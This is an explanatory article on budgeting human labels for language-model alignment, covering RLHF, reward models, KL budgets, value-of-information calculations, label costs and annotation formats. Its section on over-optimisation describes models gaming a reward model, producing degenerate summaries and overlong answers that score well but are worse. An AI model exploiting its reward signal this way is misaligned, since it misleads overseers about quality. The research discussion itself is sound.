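# How much human feedback to buy for AI alignment, and where to spend it

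## What human labels do in alignment training and testing

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. For language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, much of that effort depends on human labels. A human label is one recorded human judgement about a model's output, such as a choice between two answers, a grade or a pass/fail verdict. Developers get labels from contractors, crowdworkers, specialists and their own staff, and each label takes money or working time that could be used for something else. A developer's label budget is the amount it sets aside for labels in one project or period.

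Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a very large body of text, which teaches it a great deal but does not make it an assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example in which the untuned model Llama 3.1 405B was asked to continue a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It named George W. Bush, then continued into internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights. A model with further training gave his name and the dates of his two terms. Software can often check answers in mathematics and programming, and developers can use those checks in the further training. No program can check tact, clarity or good judgement in the same way, so developers ask people to label responses for these qualities.

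### From one comparison to a changed model

The established method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives a real example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many models. A user asked whether the model knew who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update and advised the user to check a recent source. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer. That choice is a preference comparison, a label that records which of two responses to the same prompt is better.

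The record does not show whether the annotator cared about the correct name, the caution or the fuller reply. Annotators often use a finer scale, but developers commonly reduce the answer to a binary choice before training on it. Lambert's *Preference Data* describes scales with five points and with eight (an even number rules out ties). The label also records only that one response is better than the other, and both may be wrong. Developers accept these limits because people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

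Next comes the reward model, which turns many such choices into a score for any response. Developers usually take a pretrained language model, replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number, and train it on the comparisons. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the probability that an annotator picks A is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same probability, because only the difference matters. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the formula gave to the annotator's choice. Here it is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator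 chose B, so an unlikely label changes the scores more than a likely one.

A probabilistic formula suits the data because competent people disagree. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) hired labellers to compare summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers agreed with each other on about 73% of a subset of comparisons, and the labellers agreed with the researchers on about 77%.

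In the last step, the language model writes answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. No person reads most of these answers. Much of a label's value comes from this step, because a fixed set of labels can guide training on any number of outputs. In the Reddit project, people preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times its size, trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%.

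Labels also become less useful as the model being trained changes. Lambert advises collecting comparisons on outputs from that model or a close relative, since models differ in how they write and in the mistakes they make. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes doing this at Anthropic by giving crowdworkers updated models roughly every week.

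Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, trains the language model directly on preference comparisons, without a separate reward model. Training widens the gap in probability between the preferred and the rejected response, relative to a fixed copy of the starting model. DPO simplifies the engineering but still needs the preference comparisons.

### Why optimising too hard lowers quality

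A reward model only estimates what people would say, and training strongly favours whatever raises its score. Stiennon and colleagues trained a range of summarisation models against one early reward model, optimising some much more strongly than others, and asked labellers to compare the results with the reference summaries. As optimisation increased, quality rose at first and then fell, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. When a Reddit user complained that a landlord had left a broken fridge unrepaired for a month, the heavily optimised model's summary began: "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" Its summaries of other posts used much the same phrases, whatever the subject.

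Researchers call this over-optimisation, a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) separates several mechanisms, two of which matter most here. The first is noise. A reward model's score is partly quality and partly error, so the top-scoring answers include some whose scores were raised by error. If quality and error are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, only half of the apparent gain is real. Such noise shrinks the benefit of optimisation but cannot turn it into a loss.

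The loss comes from training the model to produce outputs unlike any that the annotators judged. If longer answers were better throughout the labelled data, the reward model learns that longer is always better, and training produces ever longer answers, well past the point where length helps. Gao and colleagues had seen this in other experiments, where the model gave very long replies when a short one would have been enough.

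To restrain the process, developers need to measure how far training has moved the model. They usually use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that the trained model and the starting model give to the same responses. It is zero when the two models are identical, and its natural unit is the nat. In best-of-n sampling, the simplest form of optimisation, a model writes n answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. The divergence is then ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 nats for the best of 1,000 answers.

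Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human labellers, because tracing the whole rise and fall in true quality with human labels would have cost too much. The model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained smaller reward models on most of them. Under best-of-n sampling, true quality followed d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. Quality therefore peaks at d = α/(2β) and then declines. They chose this form using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve with a slower decline. Training the reward model on more comparisons raised true quality and reduced over-optimisation.

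A KL budget is a cap on this divergence. Developers can stop training when the model reaches the cap, or they can subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the divergence, as Stiennon and colleagues did. Both methods keep the model's outputs close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. It is unclear whether the penalty does more than early stopping. Gao and colleagues found that it did not improve true quality at any given divergence, though they warned that the result could depend on their settings. Lambert, however, holds that a higher penalty does reduce over-optimisation at a given divergence.

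The right KL budget depends on how many labels went into the reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a limit on the achievable gain that grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget, so the smaller of log M and K sets the limit. A budget well below log M wastes information already paid for, and one well above it risks over-optimisation. Ten times as many comparisons justify raising the budget by only about 2.3 nats. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter simulated labeller, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in results.

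Experiments with simulated labellers don't show whether real human data behaves the same way. Bai and colleagues split their crowdworkers' comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised language models against one while scoring them with the other. The two reward models agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the one used as the target gave higher scores than the independent one. DPO does not avoid this over-optimisation, since *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning also describes DPO-type methods, with GPT-4 as the judge of quality.

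Gao and colleagues point out a further gap, between the label and what the person really wants, that none of these experiments captures. A labeller may choose an answer that only looks right. More labels of the same kind will not fix that mistake, and a reward model that predicts the labels perfectly will reproduce it.

### Three uses of human labels

Human labels have three uses: training models, measuring them, and checking automated graders. Stiennon and colleagues paid for labels for all three in a single project.

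"Learning to summarize from human feedback" collected 64,832 comparisons for training, which took thousands of labeller hours. Each label changes the reward model only slightly, so one careless label among thousands does little harm.

The 61% and 43% figures came from human labels used to compare finished models, not to train them. For this purpose the sample has to be fair and the judges independent of the reward model, because a model optimised against a reward model will score well on it whether or not it has improved. Bai and colleagues likewise turned crowdworkers' choices into Elo scores, as used in chess, to rank their models. They also compared their best model with professional writers, and crowdworkers preferred the model about 57% of the time.

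Checking a grader means comparing its verdicts with people's verdicts on the same items. Stiennon and colleagues did this for ROUGE, a standard metric that counts the wording a summary shares with a reference. ROUGE agreed with labellers about 57% of the time on summaries from models trained by imitation. On summaries from the better model, which was trained with human feedback, its agreement fell to about 50%, no better than chance, while their reward models agreed with labellers 62% of the time. A grader that passed its check on one model may therefore fail on a later one, so the developer has to pay for the check again. A check on randomly drawn items is a random human audit.

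The three jobs are easy to confuse because the annotator's screen can look the same in each. Lambert notes that when a chatbot user picks the better of two answers, the company may use that choice to train its next model or only to compare two existing ones.

### AI labels, LLM judges and rubrics

Language models can now do much of this work in place of people. An AI label is a language model's judgement, in the same form as a human label, that the developer uses for training. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, an early and influential example, a model receives a prompt, two responses and a written principle, and picks the response that better fits the principle. Lambert estimates that an AI label costs less than a cent, while a human comparison costs a dollar or more.

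An LLM judge is a language model that grades outputs for measurement, in place of a human evaluator. An early prompt for LLM judges, from the chat benchmark MT-Bench, tells the judge to compare two answers, ignore their order and length, give a short explanation, and finish with a verdict of A, B or a tie. The same model with much the same prompt could produce AI labels. The two terms differ in how the developer uses the verdict.

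A rubric is a list of criteria, usually written by an expert, that an LLM judge can apply to many outputs. Lambert reproduces one for a prompt that asks for five obscure artefacts to put in a museum exhibit. It has five hard rules, including that the answer must list exactly five artefacts from different cultures and periods, and five looser principles about clarity and style. An hour of an expert's work on a rubric can shape thousands of grades, more than the expert could read and label in that time. Developers also have language models draft rubrics, which saves the expert's time but loses the expert's judgement.

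Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, whereas AI labels are consistent but biased. Collecting more labels averages out noise but not bias, so a developer who relies on automated grading still needs some human labels to measure the grader's bias.

A label budget thus pays for several different things that are all called labels, and whoever holds it has to decide how to divide it. How much is the next label worth, given the decision it might improve? How much does it cost to get a label that is good enough to use? How many labels should the developer buy before the next one costs more than it is worth? Which outputs should people review, when they can review only a small share? And should the judgement come from a crowdworker, a specialist, or a language model with a person checking a sample of its work?

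## Estimating what a label is worth before buying it

Developers pay for a human label before they know what it will show, so they have to estimate its value in advance. Decision theory offers a way to do this, based on the idea that information has value only if it could change a decision. A label that can only confirm what a team already planned to do may be reassuring, but it has no value by this measure.

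Raiffa and Schlaifer wrote *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961, reissued 2000) to make the theory of utility and subjective probability usable for the economics of sampling. In "Information Value Theory" (1966), Ronald Howard considered how much a construction firm should pay to learn its rivals' lowest bid before making its own. The amount is the firm's expected profit from bidding with that knowledge minus its expected profit from bidding without it. *Using social values in the prioritization of research* describes how ecologists now do the same calculation to plan monitoring programmes and to decide when to stop monitoring and act.

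### The most that any evidence could be worth

Suppose a team has retrained a model and must decide whether to ship it in place of the old one. The team believes there is a 60% chance the new model is better, in which case shipping it gains $100,000, and a 40% chance it is worse, in which case shipping it loses $100,000. Keeping the old model gains and loses nothing. Without further evidence, shipping the new model is worth 0.6 × $100,000 − 0.4 × $100,000 = $20,000 on average, so the team should ship it.

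If the team could find out for certain which model is better, it would ship only a better one. Before hearing the answer it could expect 0.6 × $100,000 = $60,000. The improvement of $40,000 is the expected value of perfect information (EVPI):

EVPI = E_θ[max_a U(a, θ)] − max_a E_θ[U(a, θ)]

Here θ is the unknown fact, a is the action, U is the payoff, and E_θ is an average over the possible facts, weighted by their current probabilities. The team chooses a after learning θ in the first term and before learning it in the second.

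No batch of labels can be worth more to this decision than the EVPI of $40,000, so the team can reject a $50,000 evaluation immediately. *A Pragmatic Bayesian Adaptive Trial Design Based on the Value of Information* applies the same bound to clinical trials. If even perfect information would be worth less than continuing the trial costs, investigators can stop without estimating the value of the next batch of data.

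### What a fallible verdict is worth

Reviewers make mistakes, so the team needs the expected value of sample information (EVSI), the value of a particular batch of imperfect labels:

EVSI = E_Z[max_a E_θ|Z[U(a, θ)]] − max_a E_θ[U(a, θ)]

Z stands for the labels the team might receive, and E_θ|Z is the average after the team has updated its beliefs on them. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* points out that this calculation happens before the team has seen any data, so it needs a statistical model of what the data might be. For a label from a human reviewer, the model can be as simple as an estimate of the reviewer's accuracy.

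Say a reviewer studies the new model's outputs and gives one verdict, "better" or "worse", which is right 70% of the time in either case. A "worse" verdict can come about in two ways:

- The new model is better and the reviewer is wrong, with probability 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18.
- The new model is worse and the reviewer is right, with probability 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28.

After a "worse" verdict, the new model is more likely to be worse than better, so the team should keep the old one. Before seeing the verdict, the team has a 0.28 chance of avoiding a $100,000 loss this way and a 0.18 chance of missing a $100,000 gain, which is worth (0.28 − 0.18) × $100,000 = $10,000 on average. A "better" verdict adds nothing because the team already planned to ship, so the EVSI is $10,000.

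If the reviewer is right only 60% of the time, the two probabilities are 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. A "worse" verdict lowers the team's confidence from 60% to 50%, where shipping and not shipping are equally good. Neither verdict gives the team a reason to change its plan, so the review is worth nothing.

Two such reviewers, working independently, are worth $4,800. The probability that both answer "worse" is 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.096 with the new model actually better and 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.144 with it actually worse, so keeping the old model in that case adds 0.048 × $100,000 = $4,800 in expected value. If the reviewers disagree, their verdicts cancel and the team ships. A third reviewer adds nothing. Two "worse" verdicts against one "better" bring the team back to 50%, so only three "worse" verdicts would stop it from shipping, and that case is worth (0.0864 − 0.0384) × $100,000, the same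 $4,800. With four reviewers, the team also stops on a three-to-one vote for "worse", which contributes $4,608. A unanimous "worse" vote contributes $3,648, for a total of $8,256.

The expected net gain is the EVSI minus the cost of the labels. If each verdict takes a specialist a day or so and costs $1,500, the figures are:

| Verdicts of 60% accuracy | EVSI | Cost | Expected net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
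| 1 | $0 | $1,500 | −$1,500 |
| 2 | $4,800 | $3,000 | $1,800 |
| 3 | $4,800 | $4,500 | $300 |
| 4 | $8,256 | $6,000 | $2,256 |
| 5 | $8,256 | $7,500 | $756 |
| 6 | $11,021 | $9,000 | $2,021 |

Four is the best number to buy. A team that asked only whether the next verdict was worth $1,500 would buy none.

A label can cost more than the reviewer's pay. In *Active-Learning for Decision-Making*, Saar-Tsechansky and Provost include the opportunity cost to a firm of showing random website visitors an offer to learn how they respond, instead of one it already knows is profitable. A chatbot company incurs a similar cost when it shows users a second, weaker answer to collect a preference comparison.

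### Why a little information can be worth nothing

In this example, a single verdict with accuracy q ≥ 0.5 has an EVSI of $100,000 × max(0, q − 0.6). Raising the reviewer's accuracy from 50% to 60% adds no value, and each percentage point above 60% adds $1,000. Many people would expect the first piece of information to be worth the most.

Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz proved in 1984 that, under fairly ordinary conditions, the first small amount of information has a marginal value of zero. Unless the information is useless in any amount, its value must then show increasing returns over some range. *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2001) restates the conditions. There are finitely many possible facts and signals, and the amount of information varies continuously upwards from zero. The probability of each signal, given each fact,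 changes smoothly as the amount leaves zero. At least one best plan of action also changes continuously, and at zero it prescribes the same action whatever the signal.

In outline, the proof starts from the case of almost no information, where the decision-maker does nearly the same thing after every signal. A little more information could then matter only by changing how likely each signal is, and those changes add up to zero because the signals' probabilities must total one.

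The ship-or-not example meets these conditions because the team starts with a clear preference for shipping, which weak evidence cannot overturn. The result fails if the decision-maker starts out indifferent, as Chade and Schlee show with two equally likely facts. If the team had thought the new model equally likely to be better or worse, the formula would be $100,000 × (q − 0.5), and the 60% verdict would be worth $10,000.

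It also fails when a signal can occur under only one of the facts, because such a signal, however rare, shows which fact is true. For example, a specialist looking for a disqualifying fault might have a 5% chance of finding one if the new model is worse, and never report one if it is better. This search is worth 0.4 × 0.05 × $100,000 = $2,000. With a 1% chance of finding a fault, it would still be worth $400, more than a guaranteed verdict from the 60% reviewer.

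Economists have asked whether the result is just an artifact of how the amount of information is measured. Chade and Schlee show that changing the scale does not remove the result once the cost of information is included. They also acknowledge several well-known models in which returns diminish from the start, most of which count independent observations. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, finds that one natural measure gives diminishing returns throughout, while an adversarial measure almost never does. Label buyers have to measure information by the number of labels, and in the table successive additional labels are worth $0, $4,800, $0, $3,456, $0 and $2,765, which diminish when counted in pairs.

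Radner and Stiglitz concluded that nobody buys small quantities of such information and that demand jumps as the price falls. The team should buy no verdicts at $2,500 each and two at $2,300, and it should not buy exactly one at any price.

A developer should value a batch of labels as a whole, because one more comparison among 60,000 will almost never change which model a team ships, but 10,000 more might. The developer can estimate how much a batch will add from the learning curve, which relates the number of labels to performance. The mix of labels matters too. *Labels or Preferences?* (2026) considers how to split a fixed budget between preference labels, which cost one unit each, and labels that also record the true outcome, which cost ρ > 1 units each. If ρ is 5, a budget of 1,000 buys 1,000 preferences, 200 full labels, or a mixture such as 500 preferences and 100 full labels.

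### Information in bits

It is often easier to measure how much information a label would provide than how much benefit it would bring. In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed judging an experiment by how much it is expected to reduce uncertainty, using Claude Shannon's measure of information. One bit is the information gained from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. *Expected Information as Expected Utility* (1979) supports this approach by noting that scientists seldom have a clear idea of the utility function that decision theory requires.

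Bits measure how much a label changes the team's beliefs, whether or not it changes the decision. The single 60% verdict carries about 0.028 bits about which model is better and is worth nothing. The search with a 5% chance of exposing a worse model carries slightly less, about 0.027 bits, but is worth $2,000. If the team has no idea whether the new model writes longer answers than the old one, a quick check would provide a full bit, but that bit would be worthless if length doesn't affect whether to ship.

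Even so, measuring information in bits can help a developer get more from a labeller's time. In *Beyond Labels*, Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) choose questions by the expected bits per second of human effort. A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit, so they also let people pick the most positive or negative word from a list and label it, or rank a whole list and mark where the positive words end. They estimated from a crowdsourced study that a plain label takes 4.4 seconds, a pick from four words 6.5 seconds and a ranking of four 17.3 seconds. Simulated annotators needed 1,310 labels, 468 picks or 191 rankings to train a classifier of word sentiment to 75% accuracy. These would take a person roughly 95, 51 and 55 minutes, so picking is the fastest method even though ranking needs the fewest questions.

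A label's value also depends on the training method that will use it. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (Sporring, 2026) reviews systems in which people correct a computer's outlines of objects in images, and distinguishes the information in a correction from the improvement it produces and the effort it takes. In one medical study, two methods started from the same predictions and received the same scribbled corrections, but one reached 87.5% on a standard measure of overlap with the true tumour core and the other reached 85.9%.

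### Choosing which label to buy next

Value of information can also guide active selection, in which a rule picks the items that people label, instead of chance. Kapoor, Horvitz and Basu (2007), in *Selective Supervision*, built such a rule at Microsoft Research for sorting voicemail. Their classifier gives each unlabelled message a probability p of belonging to a category, such as calls from people close to the recipient. For each message, the program works out the total expected cost of classification errors as it stands (J), as it would be if a person labelled the message "yes" (J⁺), and as it would be if the label were "no" (J⁻). The expected net gain from labelling the message, at a cost C, is then:

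Net gain = J − [p × J⁺ + (1 − p) × J⁻] − C

The program selects the message whose label has the highest net gain, updates the classifier with that label and repeats. It can stop when no remaining label has a positive net gain. If both kinds of error cost the same, the rule favours the messages the classifier is least sure about. If one kind costs ten times as much as the other, the rule shifts towards uncertain messages that probably belong to the category that costs more to miss.

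Kapoor and colleagues tested the rule on 207 messages that one person had received over eight months. They assumed that a label cost one cent per second of audio and an error cost $10. Starting with one labelled message per class and choosing 20 more, the rule identified close callers with 72.9% accuracy at a total cost of $518.50. Choosing messages at random gave 67.8% accuracy at a cost of $635. The rule also did better at detecting calls from mobile phones, but both methods reached only 53.2% for urgent messages, probably because the recorded features did not separate them from the rest. Errors account for most of these totals, so the size of the saving depends on the assumed $10 per error.

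That rule needs benefit and cost in the same unit. Many labelling projects can measure cost in minutes but benefit only in accuracy or some proxy for it. Return-on-investment selection avoids the conversion by ranking items on (benefit − cost) / cost. This equals benefit/cost − 1, so the order is the same whatever units the project uses. But the ranking can't be used to decide when to stop buying labels, because that requires comparing benefit with cost in the same unit.

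Haertel, Ringger and colleagues (2015), in *An Analytic and Empirical Evaluation of Return-on-Investment-Based Active Learning*, worked out when this ranking is the best possible, in the sense of giving the greatest average benefit over the whole range of spending. They derived four conditions:

- Costly items are neither more nor less beneficial than cheap ones on average.
- An item's cost and benefit do not depend on when in the sequence someone labels it.
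- Given the item and the labels already in hand, the answer to one item says nothing about the answer to another.
- The estimates of cost and benefit are exact, apart from a constant multiplier.

They checked the conditions about cost, benefit and the accuracy of the estimates on the task of marking the part of speech of each word in newspaper sentences. They simulated the annotators' working times from a study of real users. Cost and benefit were only weakly related early on and almost unrelated once the model was good. Cost estimates tracked true costs fairly well, but benefit estimates were much less accurate.

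Even a rule that treated every sentence as equally useful beat random choice when the program was given the exact costs. When the program had to estimate costs, the same rule did much worse than random choice because it kept choosing the shortest sentences, which were cheap but taught the model disproportionately little. Haertel and colleagues attribute earlier disappointing results to benefit estimates that likewise gave nearly every item a similar score, so cost decided the order. A developer who ranks chatbot conversations by estimated value per minute could also end up with mostly short, easy ones if the value estimates are poor.

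### When buying one label at a time goes wrong

Both methods are greedy, meaning they pick the best next label without planning the purchases after it. As Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge, a greedy method can stop too soon, because a set of labels may be worth buying even when no single label in it is. With the 60% reviewers, for example, a greedy buyer sees a net loss of $1,500 on the first verdict and stops, missing the $2,256 that four verdicts would bring.

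Greedy choice can also waste money if the buyer scores all the items once and buys labels for those at the top of the list. Haertel and colleagues give the example of several sentences that use the same word in the same way. Each looks valuable at first, but once an annotator has labelled one, the model learns almost nothing from the others. Rescoring after every label solves this, but a company that sends work to contractors in batches of thousands cannot wait for each answer, so it needs a rule that spreads each batch over different kinds of item.

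Looking several steps ahead would help with both failures, but there are soon too many combinations to evaluate. There are about 41 billion ways to choose four items from 1,000. A practical compromise is to estimate the value of a few plausible batches of different sizes and kinds, and to use the greedy ranking only to fill the batch with the highest estimate.

### What makes the calculation hard in alignment

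The example assumed that a better model is worth $100,000. A developer may be able to put a figure on fewer customer complaints, but a slightly more honest model has no market price. *Value of Information* suggests that decision-makers state how much they would pay for a given reduction in uncertainty. This gives a figure but no longer ties the label's value to a decision. A developer can also work backwards from the price. If shipping would gain or lose the same amount, a 70% verdict is worth a tenth of that amount in this example, so a $1,500 verdict pays for itself once the amount at stake exceeds $15,000. People who can't agree on an exact value may still agree that the stakes are well above $15,000.

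The probabilities are also guesses, and the answer is sensitive to them. If the team were 70% confident in the new model instead of 60%, a verdict that is right 70% of the time would be worth nothing instead of $10,000. An overconfident team will therefore undervalue the labels that could correct it.

One label may also inform many decisions. A preference comparison bought for one reward model may later help to train another or to check an LLM judge. Kapoor and colleagues account for this by including the number of times people will use the classifier. Kapoor and Horvitz (2009), in *Breaking Boundaries*, go further and plan the labels that improve a model together with the observations that settle the current case. Counting only the nearest decision undervalues a label, but comparisons lose relevance as models change, so counting every possible later use risks overvaluing it.

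Finally, a bad model also harms people outside the company. Suppose that shipping a worse model costs the team $100,000, as before, and costs its users and others a further $50,000. The expected value to everyone of shipping without more evidence is now 0.6 × $100,000 − 0.4 × $150,000 = $0. If the team ships only after a "better" verdict from the 60% reviewer, the expected value is 0.36 × $100,000 − 0.16 × $150,000 = $12,000. The verdict is therefore worth $12,000 to everyone combined, but still nothing to the team that would have to pay for it.

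## What a usable label costs, who should give it and how many times

A worker's pay is only part of what a label costs. The platform that recruits the worker takes a margin, somebody has to write the instructions and train people to follow them, and reviewers reject some of the results. The developer pays for the rejected labels too, so the cost of one it can use is:

Cost per usable label = (t × w + m + r) / s

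Here t is the time one label takes, w is the hourly wage, m is the platform's margin, r is the cost of review and training per label, and s is the share of labels that pass quality control.

Suppose a crowdworker takes three minutes to compare two chatbot answers. Anthropic told the news agency AFP that it requires data labellers to be paid at least $16 an hour, and at that wage three minutes of work costs $0.80. If the margin is half the wage ($0.40) and review and training add $0.30, each comparison costs $1.50. If 75% of the labels are usable, each usable comparison costs $1.50 / 0.75 = $2.00.

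Suppose a specialist paid $150 an hour spends 40 minutes grading a long answer and explaining the grade. The wage is $100, and margin at the same rate adds $50. Ten minutes of checking by a second specialist costs $25, and a share of the training costs adds $5. If 90% of the grades are usable, each usable one costs $180 / 0.9 = $200, as much as 100 crowd comparisons.

Higher pay can leave the cost of a usable label unchanged if it attracts more careful people. At $20 an hour, the crowd comparison costs $1.80 before rejections ($1.00 in wages, $0.50 in margin and $0.30 for review and training). If 90% of the labels are then accepted instead of 75%, a usable one still costs $2.00.

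Training workers costs more per label when they leave early. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, follows a writer called Katya who took work through Mercor, which supplies experts to AI developers. She wrote questions that a chatbot user might ask, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of criteria for judging other answers. Each task took several hours and then went to other workers for review. At $45 an hour, the rate in the advert that first led her to Mercor, three hours would cost $135 in wages alone. The project stopped two days after she started, so the company got only two days of work for whatever it had spent on recruiting and preparing her.

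The share of labels a buyer keeps also changes during a contract. Lambert describes a small contract, worth about $500,000 over six weeks, in which the buyer expects to discard more of the early batches because both sides are still settling what they want. If the six batches are equal and the buyer discards half of each of the first two, five-sixths of the labels remain and each costs 20% more than the contract price per label. Labels that pass every check can still go to waste. Lambert warns that data often goes stale if the buyer's training system isn't ready for it, and thinks it likely that developers never use millions of dollars' worth of the data they buy.

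### Label prices and expert pay

Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs about $1 to more than $10, while an AI label costs less than a cent. Human labels therefore cost at least 100 times as much as AI labels, and often more than 1,000 times as much.

The gap was much smaller a few years ago. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (*RLAIF vs. RLHF*, 2024) used 2023 prices to estimate that comparing two summaries cost $0.67 with a human and $0.06 with an AI. The AI figure covered two calls to GPT-4, with the summaries in opposite orders because models tend to favour one position. Each call used 830 tokens (short pieces of text) of input at $0.03 per 1,000 and 61 of output at $0.06 per 1,000, so the two calls together cost about $0.057. For the human figure, they applied Google Cloud's price for simple classification, about $0.11 per 50 words, to the 304 words an annotator would have to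 read.

Lee and colleagues' estimate leaves out the cost of training annotators, the higher price of experts and the work of setting up the AI labeller. It also covers only one person's rating per item. When they evaluated their finished models, they had three people rate each item, which would have cost about $2 per item at the same price.

*HRLAIF* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) gives labelling costs from the Chinese technology company Tencent. Having three annotators judge one pair of answers cost ¥6.3, or ¥2.1 (about $0.30) per judgement. For a prompt with nine answers, which make 36 pairs, AI labels cost ¥0.32 in total. The paper puts the human cost for the same prompt at about ¥150, although 36 pairs at ¥6.3 would come to ¥227. On either figure, human labels cost several hundred times as much as AI labels.

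Most of the current evidence on experts' pay comes from job adverts. In October 2026, PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report of hourly rates of up to $400 for a civil rights attorney, $170 for a condensed matter physicist and up to $120 for a software engineer. InvestmentNews' *Your colleagues may be teaching AI how to replace you* (2026) found a Mercor listing in July that offered financial advisers $90 to $150 an hour.

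Such headline rates are well above the middle of the market. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, a page on a job-listing site, gave a median of $50 an hour on 5 December 2026, from 3,262 advertised rates. Pay also varies widely between platforms for the same field, as the medians in AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* show:

| Field | Highest platform median, per hour | Lowest platform median, per hour |
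|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 | $37 |
| Finance and accounting | $180 | $18 |
| Law | $141 | $20 |
| Software and IT | $110 | $30 |

Some platforms hire mainly in poorer countries, which explains part of these differences. But even among roles open to US residents, the best-paying platform typically advertised more than four times the rate of the worst-paying one. Jobs within a field may also differ a lot, since a nurse and a surgeon would both count as medicine.

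These are all advertised wages, collected by a site that also sells recruitment to AI companies. They don't show what a developer pays the platform, and public figures for platform margins and survival rates are hard to find. Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of RLHF. He also says vendors often discount the first batches to win a customer, so later batches may cost more.

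A developer can at least measure its own survival rate. If 150 of 200 pilot labels survive, the true rate is probably between 69% and 81%, so a usable crowd comparison would cost between $1.85 and $2.17.

### Getting more from each minute

The way a question is asked affects how long people take to answer it and how much the developer learns from the answer. In a study of word sentiment, Martín-Urcelay and colleagues timed 83 crowdworkers picking a word from a list and 63 ranking a whole list, not counting people who failed attention checks. Each extra word in the list added about 0.6 seconds to a pick and 4.4 seconds to a ranking.

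The number of possible answers limits the information in a response. A person who ranks four words can put them in 24 orders and mark the end of the positive words in five places. That makes 120 possible answers, or at most log₂ 120 ≈ 6.9 bits. Dividing such limits by the fitted times gives:

| Question | Most information | Time | Most information per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 1 bit | 4.4 s | 0.23 bits |
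| Pick one word from four and label it | 3 bits | 6.5 s | 0.46 bits |
| Rank four words | 6.9 bits | 17.3 s | 0.40 bits |
| Rank ten words | 25.3 bits | 43.8 s | 0.58 bits |

Real answers carry less information, because they are partly predictable and partly random. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues allowed for this and estimated that ranking ten words was the best use of time among the formats they considered. Picking from a list worked best with three words. When they used different response times, which another interface might produce, picking from two words came out best.

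The advantage over plain labels is less certain, because nobody in the study gave them. The 4.4 seconds appears to be extrapolated from the other two tasks to a list of one word. The researchers also assumed that each answer is independent of the ones before it, which may not hold as people tire.

Chatbot answers take a while to read, so it makes sense to get several judgements from each reading. Nine answers to one prompt form 36 pairs. Judging each pair separately takes 72 readings, while ranking all nine answers together puts every pair in order and can take as few as nine.

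Those 36 comparisons carry less information than 36 from unrelated prompts, because some follow from others. If A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. A full ranking of nine answers carries at most 18.5 bits. Li and colleagues found that their reward model easily overfitted, learning the examples too closely, when they shuffled these pairs with pairs from other prompts, so they processed all the pairs from one prompt together.

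### One item three times, or three items once

Because annotators make mistakes, developers often buy several labels for each item and take the majority. If each label is right 70% of the time and the mistakes are independent, the majority of three is right with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78.4%. Five labels raise this to 83.7% and seven to 87.4%. If each label is right only 60% of the time, the majority of three is right 64.8% of the time.

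The developer can reach the same 78.4% for less money by buying two labels per item and a third only when the first two disagree, which happens 42% of the time. This takes an average of 2.42 labels per item instead of three.

The developer could also use the three labels on three different items. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis found in *Get Another Label?* (2008) that repeat labelling can be worthwhile when labels are noisy, and that its advantage grows when each new item costs something to obtain.

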